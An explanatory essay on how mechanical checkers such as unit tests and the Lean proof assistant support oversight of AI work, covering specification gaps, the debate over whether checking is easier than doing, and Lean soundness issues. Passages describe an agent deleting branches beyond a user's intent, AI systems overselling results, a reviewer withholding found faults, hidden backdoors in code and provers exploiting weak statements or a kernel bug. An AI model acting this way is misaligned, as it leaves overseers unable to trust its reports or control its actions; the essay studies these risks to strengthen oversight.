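# Why AI Oversight Is Easier Where a Machine Can Check the Work

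## What is a mechanical verifier, and what does it do for oversight?

A mechanical verifier, or checker, is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work by fixed rules, without human judgement. Mathematicians use checkers to confirm proofs, and programmers use them to test code. Checkers also matter for AI oversight, which is how people judge and correct what an AI system does during training and use. Some of the work people now give to AI systems has no checker, and that work requires much more human judgement.

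Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software in which statements and proofs are written as code. Lean accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to read it to learn whether it is valid. Or suppose a programmer asks the system to fix a function that removes duplicates from a list. The function comes with unit tests, small programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the tests pass, the function gives the expected results on those inputs, but the programmer still has to decide whether they are the inputs that matter.

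Now suppose a member of a software team asks the system to delete the unused branches of the team's shared repository, which holds the project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of changes within the repository. Git, a program that manages such repositories, can confirm that a branch is gone, but it has no record of whether a colleague still planned to use it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like this, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out actions themselves). A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Every command in such a sequence can run without an error and still leave the wrong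 result, and only the user or their colleagues can tell.

### The checker and its specification

A checker is a function, V(task, work), that outputs either accept or reject. For example, suppose the task is to factor 8,051 and the work is a pair of whole numbers proposed as its factors. The checker multiplies the pair and compares the product with 8,051, so it accepts 83 and 97 and rejects 83 and 99. Finding the pair takes some searching, while checking it takes one multiplication, though checking is not always so much easier than doing the task.

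The checker judges the work against a specification, the exact statement of what the work must satisfy. In this example the specification is "the product of the two numbers is 8,051". A checker is *sound* if it never accepts work that violates its specification. In symbols, V = accept implies S, where S means "the work meets the specification". A checker that compares only the last two digits of the product is unsound, because it accepts 3 and 17, whose product is 51. Accepting wrong work in this way is called a false acceptance. The opposite error, rejecting correct work, is called a false rejection. A checker that expects the smaller factor first makes this error when it rejects 97 and 83, but it is still sound.

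A checker that rejects everything is sound, so practical standards require more than soundness. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for testing AI systems, requires a checker that is "all-but-guaranteed to detect errors" and just as sure to accept correct solutions. It also calls for the task's author to rerun the checker hundreds of times and see no crashes or timeouts.

A sound checker accepts the pair 1 and 8,051 because their product is 8,051, but the answer is useless to anyone who wanted the number broken into smaller factors. The fault is in the specification, which should have required both numbers to be greater than 1. This difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted is a *specification gap*.

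In a toy example one extra condition closes the gap. Gaps in real specifications are harder to spot, even for experts. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and it allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty list meets both conditions whatever the inputs are, so a function that always returned nothing would have passed. The specification should have required the result to contain *exactly* the shared elements, where it required only that the result contain nothing else. An automated method caught the omission. It takes known correct outputs, alters them, and measures how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. (Lahiri also applies the word "sound"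 to specifications, for those that reject no correct program. That is a different property from the soundness of a checker.)

The automated method needs examples of correct output, which only someone who knows what the user wants can provide. In Lahiri's view, only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and a flawless checker for one will reject the right answer under the other. *Good Benchmarks* offers a rough test of whether a task is well specified. Two experts each write a checker from the task description, and any work that passes one checker should pass the other. The request to remove duplicates fails this test as worded, because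 the experts could read it differently.

People can narrow the gap without writing a full specification. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user say which outputs are right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The sample was small and the problems came from benchmarks, but a few well-chosen questions evidently helped a lot.

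Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a framework for admitting AI-made work into safety-critical projects, and it keeps errors by the checker strictly apart from errors in the specification. A little algebra shows why the separation is useful. Let R stand for "the work does what people wanted". Among the work that a checker accepts, the share that is wrong splits into two parts:

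$$P(\neg R \mid \text{accept}) = P(\neg S \wedge \neg R \mid \text{accept}) + P(S \wedge \neg R \mid \text{accept})$$

The part containing ¬S covers work that violates the specification but that the checker misses. A sound checker makes this part zero. All the remaining error is then the specification gap, which is work that meets the specification but still fails the people who asked for it. Tan adds that formal approval of a specification does not reduce this gap to zero. When the original requirement is in ordinary language, proof cannot in general settle whether the specification captures it, so someone with the authority to interpret the requirement has to decide.

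### What people who oversee an AI system get from a checker

Oversight requires a training signal, assurance about the output someone is about to use, and some knowledge of how the system will behave on other work. A checker helps much more with some of these than with others.

A mechanical verifier is very useful for training because developers can run it on as many attempts as their computers can produce and reinforce the successful ones, without a person grading anything. This method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. False acceptances and false rejections both harm training, because the first reward wrong work and the second withhold reward from correct work.

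False rejections matter much less when someone wants assurance about one output. As Tan notes, a sound checker that rejects correct work reduces efficiency but doesn't weaken the assurance. The guarantee applies to each case separately, so if the checker accepts a piece of work for a given task, that work meets the specification.

That guarantee does not depend on who made the work, because V takes only the task and the work as inputs. The product of 83 and 97 is 8,051 whether the pair came from a number theorist, a lucky guess or a program whose designer wishes the user harm. A sound checker therefore lets people use work from a source they do not trust. In Tan's case study, an AI system wrote a program defining the geometry of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt and went forward into the structural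 analysis without anyone first having to judge the AI system's reliability. However, the checks covered only the geometry within a declared scope, and an engineer had to judge whether the design was adequate in other respects. Some of the later stress figures looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so those criteria also went to an engineer.

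The specification matters more when the source is not trusted. An honest mathematician would hardly ever offer 1 and 8,051 as an answer, but a source that is indifferent or hostile to the task's purpose may well do so, because that is the easiest passing pair to find.

The alternative to checking each output is to inspect a sample and estimate an error rate. Tan calculates the sample size this requires in the simplest case. To establish with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, reviewers must examine 299 independent accepted outputs and find no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Even then, the result applies to the error rate across similar tasks for one version of the AI system. It does not establish that any single output is correct, and reviewers have to start again after a material change to the system.

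A checker helps little in predicting how a system will behave outside the checked task. Its result doesn't depend on where a proof came from, which makes it very useful for single outputs but uninformative about the system that produced them. A careful system, a careless one and a hostile one can all submit the same valid proof, so its acceptance does little to tell them apart. A long run of accepted proofs is good evidence that a system can prove theorems, but weak evidence about what it will do with a vague instruction and permission to delete things.

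Some people hope that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that no program can check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt this for tasks that people judge badly. Current models write well even though no program can grade an essay, but the paper argues that direct feedback on writing and similar tasks explains this better than carry-over does, because people can grade writing fairly reliably. It also argues that testing whether good performance carries over to a task requires someone who can evaluate performance on that task, and developers who could do that reliably would have had much less need to rely on carry-over.

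Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, argues that current systems tend to oversell their results and do sloppy work mostly on tasks that programs cannot easily check. He expects that the main cause is how training grades such tasks. If so, a system can have an excellent record on checkable work and a poor one on the rest. Published scores might not show this because, as *Benchmarking Real Work* points out, benchmarks tend to leave out tasks that are hard to grade.

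### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed two terms for this difference, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt. A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, meaning that someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Many tasks fall somewhere between the two.

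Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system. Progress on these has been slow. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise work they cannot reliably judge unaided) to hard fuzzy tasks, with almost no success.

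Proving a stated theorem is a task with clear criteria for success. The criteria are less clear for choosing which theorem is worth proving and for deciding whether the formal statement captures the mathematician's idea.

The function with tests is harder to place. Bowkis and colleagues list "writing code for an experiment" among their crisp examples, which seems too generous. A programming competition problem is crisp because the organisers supply a program that judges the entries. Code for an experiment seldom comes with such a program, and people often have to judge whether the code measures what the researcher intended. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details. A reader's comment beneath *Alignment is not solved* gives examples from writing a new codebase, such as how to structure the code so that others can read it, what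 to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to flag. A coding task is therefore about as crisp as its tests are complete, and two requests that look alike can differ greatly in crispness.

*Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes two ways a task can be fuzzy, and deleting unused branches is fuzzy in both. The goal is unclear, because "unused" might mean that nobody has changed the branch for three months or that the main version already contains its changes. Two experts could easily write checkers that disagree. Even if the user settles the goal by saying "delete the ones nobody needs", the result is still hard to check, because whether a branch is needed depends on the plans of several people, who may not have written them down.

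Even so, this task is usually easy to supervise in the sense that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. The person who made a branch can say in a few seconds whether it can be deleted. The practical difficulty is asking that person before the command runs, and asking again for every similar action in a long session. The judging itself also becomes harder as the series of actions gets longer. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of Leike's examples of a fuzzy question was whether an agent's long series of actions had harmed a human. Leike said that developers could pay people to answer questions like that for now, but that this would eventually stop working.

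## Is checking work always easier than doing it?

Checking the factors of 8,051 is much easier than finding them. If most work were like this, people could hand over tasks they could not do themselves and still judge the results. Jan Leike has argued that much work is easier to check than to do, including research on AI alignment. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is not true in general, especially when the person doing the work wants to fool the person checking it.

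### Certificates and the case for yes

Computer science has an exact version of the idea. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. Suppose the problem is whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. The certificate is "4 and 5", and the checker only has to add them. In symbols, for a problem x and a certificate w:

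$$x \text{ has the answer yes} \iff \exists w : V(x, w) = \text{accept}$$

The length of w and the running time of V must both be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

A list of 60 numbers has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible selections, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 36 years to try them all. Checking one proposed selection takes at most 59 additions. Faster methods than trying everything exist, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every long list of large numbers. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) mentions in a footnote the question of whether P equals NP, which is whether fast checking always implies fast solving. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't, though nobody has proved this.

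Leike extends the principle well beyond mathematics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending the strategy of OpenAI, where Leike then worked. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it.

Research is a harder case, and Leike gives some figures for it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews together take about 12. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, since NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²).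 The reviewers evidently picked up something in their 12 hours, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, so the agreement rate doesn't show how often they were right.

Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the principle holds for many tasks, "including alignment research". One argument in the essay is that if it didn't hold for alignment research, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince the others. That is a good reason to hope the principle holds, but only weak evidence that it does.

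Leike also concedes exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike adds that work by someone who wants to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work.

### The case for no

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* starts from the definition of NP, a class that contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. NP therefore can't support a claim about problems in general. At most it shows that checking is easier than solving *when checking is easy*, a much weaker claim.

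His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as a single line that prints "hello". But no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, as Alan Turing showed in 1936 and Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. A common proof supposes that such a procedure, H, exists. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D halts, and halts if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

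The difficulty extends far beyond halting. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs compute, and Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of it for tools that analyse programs. They also formalised the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else supplies. The two problems are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, because a tool can check each one. So even in computer science, the advantage of checking depends on the set of possible statements.

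Several commenters replied to Wentworth that someone who orders a program doesn't have to accept every program that halts. One suggested accepting only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. All such programs halt, so this checker is sound, but it also rejects many other programs that halt. Another commenter compared the problem to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Certifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

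Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the trouble. A verifier has to work for *any* input, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the verifier and the customer. Sending back doubtful cases doesn't help when a bad case looks fine. Requiring correctness on every input also makes checking measurably harder. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies programs that translate one problem into another. It finds that checking one on every input of a given length adds a layer of "for all" to the complexity of the problems themselves.

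Wentworth also thinks that everyday examples mislead because people select for tasks that are easy to check, which are the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to make money. Leike's sports example fits this explanation, since Leike claims that checking is easier than doing only for sports "worth watching". Wentworth thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Someone replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

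### A program with one hidden fault

Suppose a bank orders a function that calculates a transfer fee from an account number stored in 64 bits. A dishonest programmer takes a minute to add a line that sets the fee to zero for one account. A reviewer who can only run the function would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible account numbers at a billion per second. A million random tests would find the fault with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A reviewer who reads the code would notice such a crude line, so a competent cheater would disguise it as ordinary arithmetic.

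Write f for the function that the programmer delivers and g for the correct fee. The reviewer might want to establish either of two claims:

$$\text{there is a fault: } \exists x\, f(x) \neq g(x) \qquad\qquad \text{there is no fault: } \forall x\, f(x) = g(x)$$

One account number is enough to prove that the function has a fault, because anyone can run the function once on that account and see the wrong fee. The absence of a fault generally has no such short proof, because correct fees on some accounts don't rule out a wrong fee on another.

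A commenter defended the principle by arguing that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that overseers can use AI systems to write the reports. The commenter had looked at entries to an underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, likewise proposed having one language model write a codebase and another point out possible bugs for a person to confirm.

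Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that the cases that would refute this are the ones people fail to notice, and that juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the other's errors. The commenter replied that people could look for faults that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and could use fields where the right answer eventually becomes known. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

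The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about single faults. Juries are poor evidence because, as someone else in the discussion observed, jurors may misunderstand or ignore their instructions. But another reader noticed that the arrangement doesn't show that *no* faults remain, which is what the bank wants to know. An AI reviewer may stop reporting faults because the program is clean, because the last fault is too hard for it to find, or because it is withholding what it has found.

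The bank could instead ask for a proof that the function charges the correct fee on every account. No general procedure can decide whether a program computes a given function, but a machine can routinely check a supplied proof that it does. Someone first has to state the fee rule exactly and then write the proof. Wentworth, discussing code from a contractor, says that stating what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

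### Easier, or easy enough?

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which attributes to Paul Christiano the belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. Christiano is an alignment researcher who has proposed ways of delegating oversight to AI systems. Wentworth disagrees, arguing that close study of most things in the house reveals faults that the buyer didn't know to look for. For example, a badly placed chair and screen give you a sore neck, and it takes some examination to find out why.

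Mark Xu, defending Christiano, replied that this was an inaccurate account of Christiano's views. According to Xu, Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether a job candidate is any good. Another commenter on that side complained that Wentworth had replaced the claim "checking is easier than doing" with "checking is easy". The first claim compares the work of checking with the work of doing, while the second compares the work of checking with the time the reviewer has. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 300 hours to check properly, checking is easier, but a reviewer with 12 hours still can't do it. Faults in a chair refute the first claim only if building a better chair would be less work than noticing them.

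This reply preserves the claim that checking is easier than doing the work, but an overseer also needs to be able to check with the time and resources available. Wentworth answered that a single property can block delegation if people's safety depends on it and they can't verify it. Xu thought that people could verify some forms of deception by AI systems and use what they learned to change the training. But Xu put the chance of this working at "pretty low" with current understanding, so the two disagreed less in practice than their argument suggests.

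Wentworth's other example was choosing the refrigerator that best serves your own long-term values, a problem he placed outside NP. A commenter objected that it isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can write down what the answer has to satisfy. Without that specification, more computing power would not help.

### Why some work is hard to check

Even when the specification is clear, checking can be expensive. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on their labels, as Leike notes, and buyers can't tell because they don't own a laboratory. Someone has to pay for the test, but one laboratory can serve thousands of buyers.

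Other work is *slow to show results*. A commenter on Wentworth's second post described reviewing a new software feature. Reviewers can approve the code quickly, but they can't tell whether the feature was worth building until people have used it for some months. To check such a decision sooner, people need an early sign that predicts the later outcome, and they must test it on old decisions whose outcomes they know.

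Experts may also disagree about what counts as good work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and less so about conceptual research. In a comment on the essay, he adds that human evaluation has a better record in biology, physics and computer science than in philosophy or futurism. Contested work becomes checkable to the extent that it yields predictions an experiment could refute. A panel vote is a poor substitute because it only checks whether the panel likes the work.

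Sometimes checking work requires context that the reviewer doesn't have. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The launch fails. Even afterwards, the worker who built a backup connector can't tell whether it was at fault, because finding out would be a large project in itself. The company could have avoided this by writing down what each part had to do and testing it separately before the launch.

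Finally, some work is *unsafe to test*. If code might contain an attack, reviewers can't simply run it, and Leike grants that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. To check the code, reviewers need either a proof they can verify without running it or an isolated copy of the system that the code can't escape and that resembles the real system closely enough for the result to carry over.

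A task can also look uncheckable because the attempts at it are poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct answer, so a checker would have found nothing in their work to credit.

### How preparation makes work checkable

Wentworth is right that checking work is not easier than doing it as a general rule. His critics are right that people can often make it easier, because the difference in difficulty depends on both the task and its specification, and people have some control over both. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search among the tasks that are easy to verify, since a click shows whether a link is real. A click is enough if the specification is "the link works", but if it is "the page supports the claim", someone has to read the page.

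One way to prepare is to ask for evidence along with the work. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard for someone who receives only the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the factors, the check is quick. Another way is to restrict what people may submit. A commenter on Wentworth's first post pointed out that most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code of web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out.

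Preparation costs something, so it pays only if people use it often enough. If it takes K hours to prepare a check, g hours to do the task and c hours to check it, with c less than g, then preparing and checking is cheaper than doing the work once the number of tasks n satisfies

$$n > \frac{K}{g - c}$$

If preparation takes 200 hours, and each task takes 10 hours to do and 1 hour to check, checking takes less time in total than doing the work from the 23rd task onward. Wentworth's contractor delivers only one piece of code, so a formal specification saves no time if it takes as long to write as the code. An AI developer may use the same specification for thousands of attempts in training. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it. If he is right, the developer has a further reason to write the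 specification.

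## What does a proof assistant guarantee about a mathematical proof?

Mathematicians have already done much of the preparation that lets a machine check a proof. Many use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone who proves a new theorem can cite these results instead of proving them again.

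Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. For the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, the work took about 20 person-years. In 2026 AI systems began doing this work in days, and some of the proofs they produce are far too long for anyone to read.

If Lean accepts one of these proofs, the theorem follows from the axioms that the proof uses, unless the *kernel*, the small core of Lean that does the final checking, has a bug. The theorem as written in Lean may also differ from the one people think they have proved.

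### How the kernel checks a proof

In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. The kernel can therefore check a proof just by confirming that it has the right type.

Take the statement "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Lean, the statement and its proof look like this:

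```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The symbol ∧ means "and". The arrow means "implies", but it also stands for a function, because a proof of this statement is a function that turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". The second line is that function, which Lean users call the *proof term*. It takes a proof h, made up of a proof of A (h.1) and a proof of B (h.2), and returns them in reverse order.

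The kernel works out the type of the term piece by piece. Since h.2 proves B and h.1 proves A, the pair proves B ∧ A, so the whole function has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the function would have the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would reject it.

Proof terms can be enormous, so people rarely write them directly. They use *tactics*, programs that search for the next steps, or they ask a language model to write the proof. Lean's elaborator fills in the details the author left out. None of these has to be reliable. If a bug in a tactic or an error by the model makes the proof invalid, the resulting term has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it.

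### Axioms and placeholders

Every proof depends on axioms, which are statements that people accept without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets them treat related objects as equal, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

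An author can also add an axiom, even if it is false or is the theorem itself. A more common problem is `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet. It lets an author sketch a long argument by assuming a lemma and proving it later. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom that proves anything.

Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these marks appear even if the proof uses a lemma from another file that depends on `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem uses, directly or indirectly.

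Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why the axiom list is worth reading. The security company found that a function for cutting a piece out of a text gave one answer under Lean's logical definition and another when it ran as compiled code. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, so the company could use both answers to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The blue check marks appeared even though the kernel was working correctly, but the axiom list had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on trusting the compiler.

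### Checking a proof from a source nobody trusts

The Lean manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Caution makes sense because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. A hostile program could change the notation so that a line resembling Fermat's Last Theorem means something trivial. It could also tamper with stored results or delete the user's files.

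For such cases the manual recommends Comparator, a tool that developers first built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the file's programs can do, and exports the results as plain data.
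2. It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
3. It confirms that the proof uses no axioms other than those the user has allowed.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again, outside the sandbox, where the solution's programs can't interfere. The user can also have it run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

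The user still has to trust the sandbox, at least one of the kernels, and the challenge file with everything it imports. None of these comes from the party that wrote the proof.

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known test of these methods at scale. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic's account of the work, recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and that a reviewer's question two months later exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Wiles gave the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean version in about eleven days. The Lean version has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

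According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, AI agents wrote all of the Lean code except a one-line statement of the goal, which people wrote. The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes waste time, but they can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean's kernel would reject a proof of a false lemma.

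The platform marked the theorem "Proved" on 17 August, but it had checked each piece separately, assuming the pieces below it were correct. Pieces that passed could still depend on one another in a circle, so the team recompiled everything and then built it as a single project, in which a proof can use only what comes before it. The build would have failed if the theorem had used `sorry` or any axiom beyond the three standard ones. Comparator then matched the statement to a reference file that imports only Mathlib and ran the whole proof through the kernel again, and Nanoda also accepted the proof.

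### When the statement is wrong

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example of a bad statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In ordinary notation it is

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \geq 3 \implies a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This statement is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

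This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it has a proof, and often an easy one. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the conjecture's exact equation with a difference that Lean cuts off in this way. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upward, although 3 + 3 is not 20. In a test on 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 did not add up to the number in all but one case. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the statement that Karazoupis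 wrote.

A similar loophole can appear when the user leaves part of the statement for the prover to fill in. Reservoir describes a challenge of the form "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if X", where the prover is supposed to replace X with "true" or "false" and prove the result. A prover could instead replace X with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The statement would then be trivially true, and proving it would not show whether the hypothesis is true. Reservoir therefore says that a further verifier, possibly a person, must always check what the prover filled in.

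Mismatches also occur when nobody is trying to cheat. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of those 290 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement" and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered more. Still, a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

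*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the written and formal versions in the release differ, some subtly. The problem can also occur in smaller collections. After reading Buzzard's post, the website Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved (*The Footprint Moved*).

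An expert can spot the zero in Buzzard's one-line example, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement, including the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that belong to no larger family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

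Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes some sense, because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, that group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally lets in far too many groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove, much as Karazoupis's subtraction did for Goldbach's conjecture.

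Definitions that appear only inside a proof carry no such risk. Anthropic's proof uses restricted versions of several well-known theorems, and the team warns in the documentation against citing them as the general results. They can't weaken the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it doesn't refer to them. The team also used Lean to derive Mathlib's statement of the theorem from their own. This is a good check when a second version exists, because two people who formalise a statement separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, and Lean can check whether one version implies the other.

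### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it. It contained no `sorry` and used no extra axioms.

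According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept an expression of the wrong type there. That was enough to prove "false", and therefore anything else. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had run an old version with an unrelated bug. The proof passed both kernels because this bug made nanoda accept the expression that Lean had failed to check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

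On 28 July, three days after the false proof became public, Kiran Gopinathan traced the fault, reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced the repaired version the same day and noted that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

Nobody was likely to hit this bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. To trigger it, a prover had to write a program that bypassed the front end and sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

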